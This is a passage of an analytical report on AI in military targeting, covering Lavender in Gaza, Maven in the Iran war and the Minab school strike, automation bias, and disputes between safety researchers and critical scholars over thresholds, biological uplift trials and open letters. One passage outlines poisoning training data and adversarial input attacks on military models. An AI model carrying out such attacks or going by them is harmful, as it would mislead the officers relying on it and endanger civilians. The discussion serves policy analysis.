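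These figures are not enough to calculate how many people were killed by mistake. Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, and the army did not bomb them all. The 10 percent error rate reportedly came from intelligence staff manually checking a few hundred names for links to Hamas. If the army defined those links too broadly, more than 10 percent of those marked were not lawful targets. One officer described 20-second checks as normal practice early in the war, but other people may have checked some targets again later. There is also no published error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so the figures don't show whether the software made identification worse.

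Strikes on correctly identified militants may have endangered civilians more than mistaken identity did. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. Under that rule, a strike on a correctly identified man at home could kill far more civilians than a strike on a wrongly identified man who was alone. More accurate software would not have changed the limit, because commanders set it.

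### Weber's account of algorithmic warfare

Weber argues that the method itself causes the mistakes, so they would persist as the software matured. She traces the method back to Vietnam, where American patrols collected information about villagers, and IBM mainframes sorted it to predict insurgent activity and produce kill lists. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies turned to social network analysis, which maps who is in touch with whom. Someone who often contacts a suspect becomes more suspicious, even if he is only a relative or a friend. Analysts often followed such links for two or three steps. If everyone had 50 contacts, with no overlap, two steps would lead to 2,500 people and three to 125,000.

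These programs search for correlations, things that have occurred together in the past, without testing whether one causes the other. Weber points out that governments have no agreed definition of a terrorist. Officials are also afraid of missing one, so they set broad criteria and the list grows. The FBI's watchlist doubled in six years to about two million people. Tens of thousands complained about being on it, and in 98 percent of those cases the only reason was that the person's name resembled someone else's.

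She calls the procedure "tinkering" because analysts keep recombining data until something looks useful. A failed attempt also yields data, so failure seldom ends a project. In her view, error is a built-in part of how these systems "optimise", not a weakness.

That goes too far, because every way of identifying fighters, including informants and human analysts, produces errors, and correlations can predict very well when somebody can check them against reliable answers. The number of errors also depends on the cut-off. With a higher one, Lavender would presumably have produced a shorter list with fewer innocent people on it, but missed more militants. Weber is more convincing about why an army at war would not choose the shorter list. Abraham's sources described heavy pressure to find enough targets, and a higher cut-off would have produced fewer.

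Weber also notices a reversal in how armies talk about AI. Critics had demanded meaningful human control because they thought AI might escape it. Armies now present AI as an aid to obeying the law, since the software proposes a target, assesses whether an attack would be legal and passes the target to a lawyer. She suspects that the lawyer often has very little time because there are so many targets.

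### Automation bias and the officer's control

Weber argues that officers accepted Lavender's names so readily both because they were under pressure to find targets and because people tend to grant machines high authority. She calls this tendency "machine bias", though psychologists usually call it automation bias.

Researchers have found automation bias in experiments. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and gave advice. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had its help missed problems that it failed to report, and they followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better at monitoring. More recently, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those who knew least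 about AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

Neither experiment involved soldiers deciding whom to kill, and neither can prove that automation bias was at work in Gaza. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds because his commander wants more targets may know perfectly well that the computer makes mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn's result suggests that training could make people less credulous, but it would be of little use to an officer whose superiors expect him to hurry.

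The officers whom Abraham describes had only nominal control. Meaningful human control requires a person to understand, judge and be able to stop each use of force. These officers could stop an attack, but they did not know why Lavender had chosen a man, and they had nothing to judge except his sex. Their check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but even a conscientious officer could not use it to catch a man marked because his name resembled a militant's.

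Commanders above the approving officer still had control. They decided where to set the cut-off, how much checking to require and how many bystanders a strike could kill, and they could have changed any of these at any time. The approving officer had little control because other people had arranged the work that way, so it would be misleading to describe Gaza as a case of humans losing control of machines.

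### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme that Google left after its employees protested. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Officers plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame* reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

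The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Senior US officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

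A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure doesn't measure the time spent on each decision, because many people worked at once and could have prepared much of the list before the war. Repeating the Lavender calculation for Maven would require data on how many people reviewed the targets and for how long.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes were bound to follow. He also questioned the purpose of the speed, saying that armies use these systems to generate as many targets as possible and that leaders have confused this with winning. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces. Suchman had made much the same complaint about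 precision.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, and Iranian state media reported 182. In September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its investigators had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

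In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to people familiar with the American inquiry's preliminary findings, the United States had probably fired the missile because of an intelligence error on the target list. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but an official told KEYT that the failures went back years and needed further study. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still released nothing when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November.

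The causes are therefore known mainly from leaks, which support more than one explanation. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. American planners believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Public information showed a school there, and newer satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer with only the old material had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. The Decoder reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the building as a school, and described flaws in the databases that hold such information. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Former officials cited by O'Connor said that AI-supported systems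 largely performed as programmed in the war, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Outdated information can kill people even when no AI is involved. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because nobody had recorded its new address in the targeting databases. If Maven only passed on an entry that officials had failed to update, it may have worked as intended. But engineers can decide whether a program warns its users that an entry is ten years old, and a program without such a warning can be badly designed even if it works as intended.

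Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. But its accuracy seems to have mattered little in Minab, where by most accounts the missile hit the building that somebody had put on the target list. The strike is an unusually clear example of Suchman's distinction between hitting a target and choosing the right one.

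Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, explained to O'Connor how AI could have contributed. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and software that copies what an army already does can "speed up that type of error". If one entry in every thousand is as badly out of date as the one for Minab, an army that strikes 100 targets will probably have no such disaster. An army that strikes 13,000 should expect about 13, and it will have less time to catch each error beforehand.

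Software could also prevent some of these errors. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. This would be inexpensive, and it is a reasonable argument against the view that an army with less AI is always safer. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so they don't get them. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir, which may see a market for such features.

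Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require whether or not a computer helped. It also complicates the argument about approval times. Requiring officers to spend at least ten minutes on each name might have saved lives in Gaza, but an officer could have studied the old file on Minab for an hour and still approved the strike. He needed a recent picture or the note that the military had missed.

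### Whether decision support matters more than autonomy

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars, an organisation that counts civilian casualties, published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, has used it to argue that error-prone AI is leading to faulty decisions and civilian deaths in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. If she and Weber are right, the campaign against autonomous weapons has focused on the less urgent problem. A treaty that banned every autonomous weapon would have allowed Lavender and Maven, because an officer approved the targets. It might even encourage such systems, because an army could comply by having someone press a button to approve each target.

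This is a strong argument about present harm, but autonomy still matters. The public knows about the 20 seconds only because officers in the chain later talked to a journalist. Some of them might have refused an order, whereas a swarm of drones would not refuse orders or talk to journalists. Russell's fear of attacks by tens of thousands of drones also remains, because a small group without an army could not find enough people to approve the attacks, but would not need them if the drones were autonomous.

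But Russell's remedy, having a person judge each attack, is weaker than it looked before Gaza. At 20 seconds each, a hundred officers could approve 10,000 attacks in about 33 minutes. Human approval limits mass killing only if the person takes time to think about each attack. Russell therefore has his own reason to care about what Weber and Khlaaf describe, even though he was willing to let armies use AI for intelligence analysis.

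### What safety researchers said

Khlaaf and two co-authors complained in 2024 that discussion of AI's dangers focused on hypothetical weapons while armies were already using AI to find targets. A blunter version of the charge is that safety researchers have ignored the targeting systems already in use.

That claim is false if taken literally. The Future of Life Institute publicised the 2018 letter against Project Maven, and Bengio signed it. In 2023 the institute released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film about decision support rather than autonomous weapons, in which AI advises the commanders of nuclear forces and helps to start a war. The Center for AI Safety has covered automated warfare in its newsletter.

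The charge is stronger as a complaint about priorities. The letter and the film predate the reports about Lavender, and the film was about a catastrophe that has not happened. Aguirre set targeting software aside, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out single-purpose programs like Lavender. Some safety researchers may well have condemned Lavender as individuals, but it did not become a central case in their field the way it did for critical scholars.

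The usual reply is that AI safety researchers study future systems. Human rights organisations, journalists and lawyers were already investigating Gaza, while very few people were working on how to control AI that is more capable than its makers. A researcher who can contribute to the second problem does not have to justify working on it instead of the first. Lavender also, by all accounts, did roughly what the army wanted, and was not an AI pursuing its own aims.

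This is a reasonable defence of how individuals spend their time, but a less convincing reason for the field to learn nothing from Gaza. Safety researchers want to know whether people can supervise a system that works faster than they do and whose reasons they cannot see. The officers in Abraham's reporting were in that position, and their supervision failed because their superiors wanted more output than anybody could check, which has little to do with the technology. A company in a hurry could easily put its own staff in the same position with a much more capable system.

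The line between present and future systems has also moved. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) described the reported use of Anthropic's model Claude in the strikes on Iran. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government legal brief later revealed that the Pentagon was also using Grok in Maven. Claude and Grok are general-purpose models of the kind that safety researchers study, so at least part of Maven now falls within their subject even on the narrowest definition.

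## The dispute over what "safety" means in military AI

By the time American forces reportedly used Claude against Iran, researchers had been arguing for more than a year about whether AI companies' safety tests have any bearing on war. When a company calls its model safe, it usually means that the model is unlikely to help a terrorist build a biological weapon or to pursue aims of its own. In engineering, a safe system, such as a railway signal, is one that will almost never fail in a way that kills someone. A model could therefore pass all of its maker's tests and still be far too unreliable to choose a target.

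Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute have developed this criticism in two papers. Khlaaf has worked with some of the people she criticises. In 2020 she co-wrote a report on how to check AI companies' claims, along with Yoshua Bengio, Paul Scharre and dozens of others, and in 2022 she and several OpenAI researchers published a study of the hazards of code-writing models.

### Hypothetical weapons and actual targeting

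Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (*Mind the Gap*, 2024) argue that AI policy has focused on the danger that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They call this danger hypothetical and contrast it with the AI targeting already under way in Gaza.

Their main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. It required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological. Almost no existing model reached the threshold, and a small program built only to find targets might never come near it. This is a fair criticism of the order, but it doesn't show that worry about pandemics pushed targeting off the agenda. Governments also wanted to use AI for targeting, which is a simpler reason for them to leave it out.

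Much of the paper is about personal data. Companies train foundation models on huge collections of web pages and purchased records, which contain a great deal of information about ordinary people that advertisers and intelligence services can use. Keeping a model's inner workings secret gives limited protection, because outsiders can use its answers to test whether a particular record was in the training data, recover some of the records, or train a copy of the model. Even making a model "unlearn" a record can expose that record, though the study that Khlaaf and colleagues cite for this concerned simple models.

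Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* that Ukraine cannot build its own Lavender because it has no detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. On this view, a strong privacy law also serves as arms control by limiting the data available to build such systems.

Lavender fits the argument about commercial models less well. As Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, it is not a foundation model, and it ran on surveillance data about Gaza. Removing personal data from ChatGPT's training set would not have taken anyone off Lavender's list. In another of their examples, somebody connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service and used a language model to work out strangers' names and jobs. The service found the relevant web pages during the search, so removing personal data from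 the model's training set might not have helped either.

The sabotage risks the paper describes should worry generals as much as privacy campaigners. Poisoning means planting false material where companies will collect it for training. If an enemy fills the web with pictures of its missile launchers labelled as milk lorries, a model trained on them may later give an officer the same false label. An adversarial attack comes after training, when the enemy alters the model's input, perhaps by painting a pattern on a roof. The people who label data or rate a model's answers could also corrupt it. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that debates about meaningful human control consider only the person who oversees the decision, not these workers.

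Armies normally demand traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, but nobody can provide one for data scraped from the whole web. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may have to separate military models from commercial ones. They also want limits on the flow of personal data to cover models trained on it, and safeguards against agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

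Giving the military its own separate models would do more to protect an army from sabotage than to protect civilians from that army. Officers with a secure model could still set a low cut-off score and spend only 20 seconds checking each name. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a purely military model would remain inaccurate. They also write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, a claim that looks weaker now than when they made it. Their argument for separation doesn't depend on that claim, because even a very capable model can learn from poisoned data.

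### Failure rates and capability thresholds

Six months later, Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning.

They take Chauncey Starr as their model of how to do it properly. Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the field of risk analysis. He held that "how safe is safe enough?" is partly a question about values, so engineers should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He considered a society autocratic if its experts also made that decision.

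Before engineers approve a system, they set a numerical limit on how often it may fail. For a protective device, such as one that shuts down a reactor, they can use a scale of safety integrity levels. A device at level 4, the strictest, may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed, while one at level 1 may fail up to once in ten. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the device is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

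AI companies test whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, whereas the engineer's number sets a limit on failure. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave it 42 programming problems that would each take a person more than an hour. Solving more than half of them, averaged over ten runs, would have been a warning that the model was becoming able to do long pieces of work by itself. It solved 16.6 on average, or 40 percent. A model that solved none of the problems would also have passed, so passing this test doesn't show that a model is reliable.

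Capability thresholds are meant to address misuse, which failure rates cannot measure. A failure rate describes how often a device malfunctions, but a model that gives a murderer the help he asks for has not malfunctioned. Nor can anyone list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Khlaaf and West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear technology and cybercrime, and that engineers do not mean this by "safety". They may be right about the word, but that does not make misuse less dangerous.

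They are more persuasive about who sets the thresholds and how firm those thresholds are. In another test of Opus 4, Anthropic had decided that it could not rule out a worrying level of skill if the model succeeded in 20 percent or more of attempts. The model succeeded in 33 percent. Anthropic then declared the test "saturated" and relied on others, in most of which the model scored well below the limit. That is defensible, since the test could only rule the skill out, but it left the company to decide what exceeding its own limit meant after the model had exceeded it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Starr would have wanted an elected body to choose these limits, but none did.

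An engineering standard would be very demanding for software that proposes targets. If a wrong name counts as a failure, level 4 would have allowed about four among Lavender's 37,000 names. At the reported error rate of 10 percent there were 3,700, which would only just qualify for level 1. Proving compliance would also be hard. To be 95 percent confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester must run about 30,000 cases without an error and know the right answer to each. An army might be able to do that for tanks but, if Suchman is right, not for suspected militants. Even a perfect test record would be weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy trying to fool it.

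Khlaaf and West would presumably conclude that armies should not use such software, partly because they refuse to compare it with people. They argue that average human performance is the wrong benchmark because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. This is the weakest part of their case, since the American analysts who identified 84 percent of objects correctly would not reach even level 1. If a program made fewer mistakes than those analysts, rejecting it for missing an engineering standard could lead to more civilian deaths.

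### The companies enter defence

While this argument developed, the companies that spoke most about AI catastrophe began to work with armed forces. OpenAI's usage policies once banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI removed the second ban on 10 January 2024. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2025), OpenAI describes that day's revision as an attempt "to be clearer" and does not mention the military.

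Lucy Suchman told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense. She said it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a warfighting system while denying any involvement in weapons. On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data to "detect, assess and respond to" threats from the air.

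This was a mild beginning, since the targets were drones and the purpose was to protect people, but it was the kind of work Suchman had predicted. Six weeks earlier, on 24 October, OpenAI (2024) had written that it prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Helping shoot down drones would seem to violate at least the ban on destroying property.

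Anthropic took a similar path. In June 2024, it announced exceptions to its usage policy in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, letting selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, on censorship and on disinformation. On 7 November, it joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) lists intended uses including finding patterns in large amounts of data and preparing for urgent operations. Google dropped its pledge on weapons three months later. By October 2025, Anthropic was planning to let the Pentagon use Claude for cyber operations with a human in the loop, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

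OpenAI and Anthropic continued to forbid weapons while accepting work that comes before an attack, much as Google had done in 2018. Such a rule might not stop a company from helping to build a system like Lavender.

OpenAI later became more specific. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three restrictions in the company's contract with the Pentagon: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It adds that the democratic process should settle many of the most important questions and that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Starr thought much the same about engineers. However, Congress had not settled these questions when the companies signed their first defence deals, so in practice the companies and the Pentagon settled them.

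### Whether the warnings helped to arm the state

Some critics think the safety movement helped bring this about. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, published by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution in March 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, makes this argument most neatly. Anthropic and its rivals had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread, with themselves as the responsible keepers. But if AI is that dangerous, the paper argues, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does. On this account, officials agreed with the companies about the danger but not about who should control the technology.

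This argument about who should control a dangerous technology is hard to rebut, but there is less evidence that officials were thinking this way, because the article quotes none of them comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Its author also doubts that the military uses generative AI in the way the warnings suggest, and thinks it is used mostly for text, code, analysis and simulation. A government could want that kind of help, and object to a supplier's conditions, without believing that AI resembles an atomic bomb.

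Khlaaf and West make the broader charge that "AI safety" proponents are using fears of an arms race and of extinction to speed up military adoption of AI. The chronology counts against the idea that such warnings created the Pentagon's interest in AI. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than it could handle. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, called AI a key part of the Pentagon's approach to innovation, but cautioned that most available tools were not mature enough to meet its ethical principles.

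Khlaaf and West also quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". They blame the safety movement for this too, arguing that talk of alignment made "safety" easy to mock because people no longer associated the word with things like reliable power plants. They may be right, but an official who mocks the movement's warnings is not pursuing AI weapons because of them.

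The charge has more force against people who conclude from the warning that democracies should lead in AI. Saying that AI will decide the balance of power gives every government a reason to want it first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has embraced this reasoning. Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* quotes his hope that democracies can turn their superiority in AI "into a durable advantage". Khlaaf and West cite "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage", an article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official. OpenAI also wrote in October 2024 that democracies should keep the lead. For people with this view, supplying a democratic army is part of making AI safe, and it also brings in revenue.

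Other safety researchers want everyone to stop developing more powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing to AGI, even for the country that might win. A general halt would deprive the Pentagon of new models too, so it makes little sense to accuse people who support one of wanting to accelerate military AI. They cannot control who uses their warnings, but neither can anyone else who warns about a weapon, including Suchman.

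The two camps disagree mainly about what happens if only the careful developers stop. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but not against a pause that binds every developer. It also doesn't show that a company has to sell to an army to stay at the frontier.

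### Pandemics and help for novices

Safety researchers can also reply to *Mind the Gap* that an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting system has. Anthropic's threshold for AI that helps create new biological weapons refers to harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts, more than a hundred times the 60,000 deaths that Current Affairs gives for Gaza. If AI raised the probability of such a pandemic by one percentage point, the expected death toll would rise by 70,000. That is comparable to the toll in Gaza, for which AI was only partly responsible.

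Nobody knows whether AI raises the probability by that much, but there is now some evidence about whether it helps novices. In an Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes this trial and lists no such trial for six other companies. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Claude Opus 4 advised novices more effectively than earlier models had, and Anthropic released it with stronger protections as a precaution.

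Growing a virus takes much more than writing a plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with the practical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

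Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The people with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

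These results partly support both sides. AI clearly did not give beginners the skills of virologists in the summer of 2025, which supports Khlaaf's complaint that policymakers were treating a possibility as if it were established. But newer models are more capable. In July 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones. This was a company's cautious judgement about its own product rather than a measured effect on people in a laboratory. Even so, the danger is no longer merely hypothetical, because AI has given novices a small measured benefit and models are improving rapidly. The possible death toll justifies giving it a high priority.

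Looking only at terrorists is not justified. Current Affairs complains that the "bad actors" in AI companies' scenarios never seem to include the US Department of Defense. This is slightly unfair to Anthropic, whose policy considers users backed by powerful states, but only at its threshold for AI that can automate research. At the lower threshold for known biological weapons, the company worries about individuals and small groups, while the military is one of its customers.

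An army could also use the design of the biology trials to test its claims about targeting software. It could give one group of officers the software and another group the same intelligence without it, then ask both to judge old cases in which investigators later established who the people were. The results would show whether the software reduced mistakes or only produced names faster, and would supply the human comparison that Khlaaf and West leave out.

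## Open letters on advanced AI since 2023 and who refused to sign

In 2015 Suchman and Russell signed the same letter against autonomous weapons, for different reasons. In March 2023 another open letter started an argument over which of AI's dangers deserve priority, and that argument was already bitter when *Mind the Gap* appeared in 2024. The March 2023 letter was the first of four public statements in which safety researchers and their allies warned about advanced AI in general. Some critical scholars signed these statements too, but several well-known critics of the AI industry publicly rejected the first one. None of the four included a demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

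### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not stop. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and an "out-of-control race", but did not mention weapons or armies. A pause would barely have affected targeting software. Lavender, for example, was not a foundation model, and according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause did not apply to systems already on the market.

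The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The signatories, who numbered more than 350 at the launch (Goudarzi, 2023), asked the world to treat possible human extinction from AI as a priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a law, treaty or pause, and mentioned nuclear war only as a comparison.

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody may do with AI, and to enforce the agreement. Russell's centre at Berkeley organised the campaign with two other non-profits, and the journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The main text refers only to "national and international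 security concerns". Autonomous weapons appear in the accompanying questions and answers, where one example of a red line is a ban on weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The organisers say the campaign is not about endorsing particular red lines, so signing it did not commit anyone to opposing autonomous weapons.

The main text uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which disarmament campaigners introduced for weapons. Here it refers to humanity's control of advanced AI, which many experts expect to become harder to maintain.

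The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is the most drastic of the four. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and strong public support for it. The preamble lists "national security risks" but not weapons. The ban would presumably apply to armies too, but they could keep using every targeting system that Weber and Khlaaf have criticised.

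The Future of Life Institute organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons but left weapons out of both its general statements. It remained interested in weapons, and released *Artificial Escalation* in the same year as the pause letter. It seems to have treated weapons and advanced AI as separate campaigns.

### Who signed

The pause letter has 31,810 signatures. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of an early list, includes Peter Asaro, the ICRAC founder who wrote the 2018 letter on Project Maven with Suchman and Irani. It also includes Stuart Blume, an emeritus professor of STS in Amsterdam, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, and Paddy Walker, who wrote a doctorate on the obstacles to deploying autonomous weapons. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported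 that several early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, so the list should be treated with some caution. Suchman, Weber and Schwarz are not among the first 837 names, which are less than 3 percent of the total.

The extinction statement required nothing of its signatories, so Angela Kane, formerly the UN's most senior disarmament official, and Torsten Reil, joint chief executive of the German military AI company Helsing, could both sign it. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied nuclear weapons scientists and drone warfare, and Nick Couldry, a media sociologist and critic of how technology companies collect data, also signed, but so did Ronald Arkin, who thinks autonomous weapons could fight more justly than soldiers.

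The Global Call began with more than 200 people and 70 organisations and has grown to over 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories include Kate Crawford, who had signed the 2018 letter against Maven, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Peace Movement Aotearoa, a New Zealand peace group, also signed, though most of the organisations on the list work on AI and digital policy.

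More than 700 people signed the superintelligence statement at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total later passed 134,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The names at the top of the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), include Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. None of the people named there is a critical scholar or runs a disarmament organisation. A scholar who had spent years criticising Obama's drone strikes might also hesitate to sign alongside Rice.

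The list of signatories doesn't show whether Suchman read the pause letter and rejected it, disliked one clause or never received it. The best evidence of refusal comes from people who explained why they didn't sign.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work that the pause letter cites is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that compares language models to parrots because they string words together without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, accused the letter's signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who runs the research institute DAIR, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington.

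They wrote that the signatories had addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do. They also wanted a say for immigrants facing automated border controls, content moderators with post-traumatic stress and artists whose work companies had taken, not only for technology leaders or academics who depend on Silicon Valley money.

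Parts of the reply by Gebru and colleagues closely resemble what critical scholars had written about weapons. They objected to describing software as a "mind" because this shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. Weber had made a similar objection to the word "autonomous". They also denied that the race to build larger models was inevitable, and called it a series of decisions "driven by the profit motive". Suchman has said much the same about the arms race with China. But the reply doesn't mention weapons or war either. In 2023, both sides of the best-known dispute about AI's dangers left out the subject on which safety researchers and critical scholars had worked together.

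The complaint that the signatories addressed no present harm is overstated. They asked first about propaganda, and they called for watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that they had proposed watermarks themselves in 2021. They were right that the signatories had ignored exploited workers and the taking of data. But they also described AI with "human-competitive intelligence" as imagined, which looks wrong now that models match skilled people at many kinds of work.

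Safety researchers usually answer that governments can deal with both kinds of danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* urges them to "also seriously confront" the threat to human existence while they address misuse and misinformation. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter proposing three American policies against current and future harms. This is a good answer where one law serves both purposes. Making companies disclose how they built a model, for example, would help both people whose data they took and people worried about losing control of the model.

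### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of AGI

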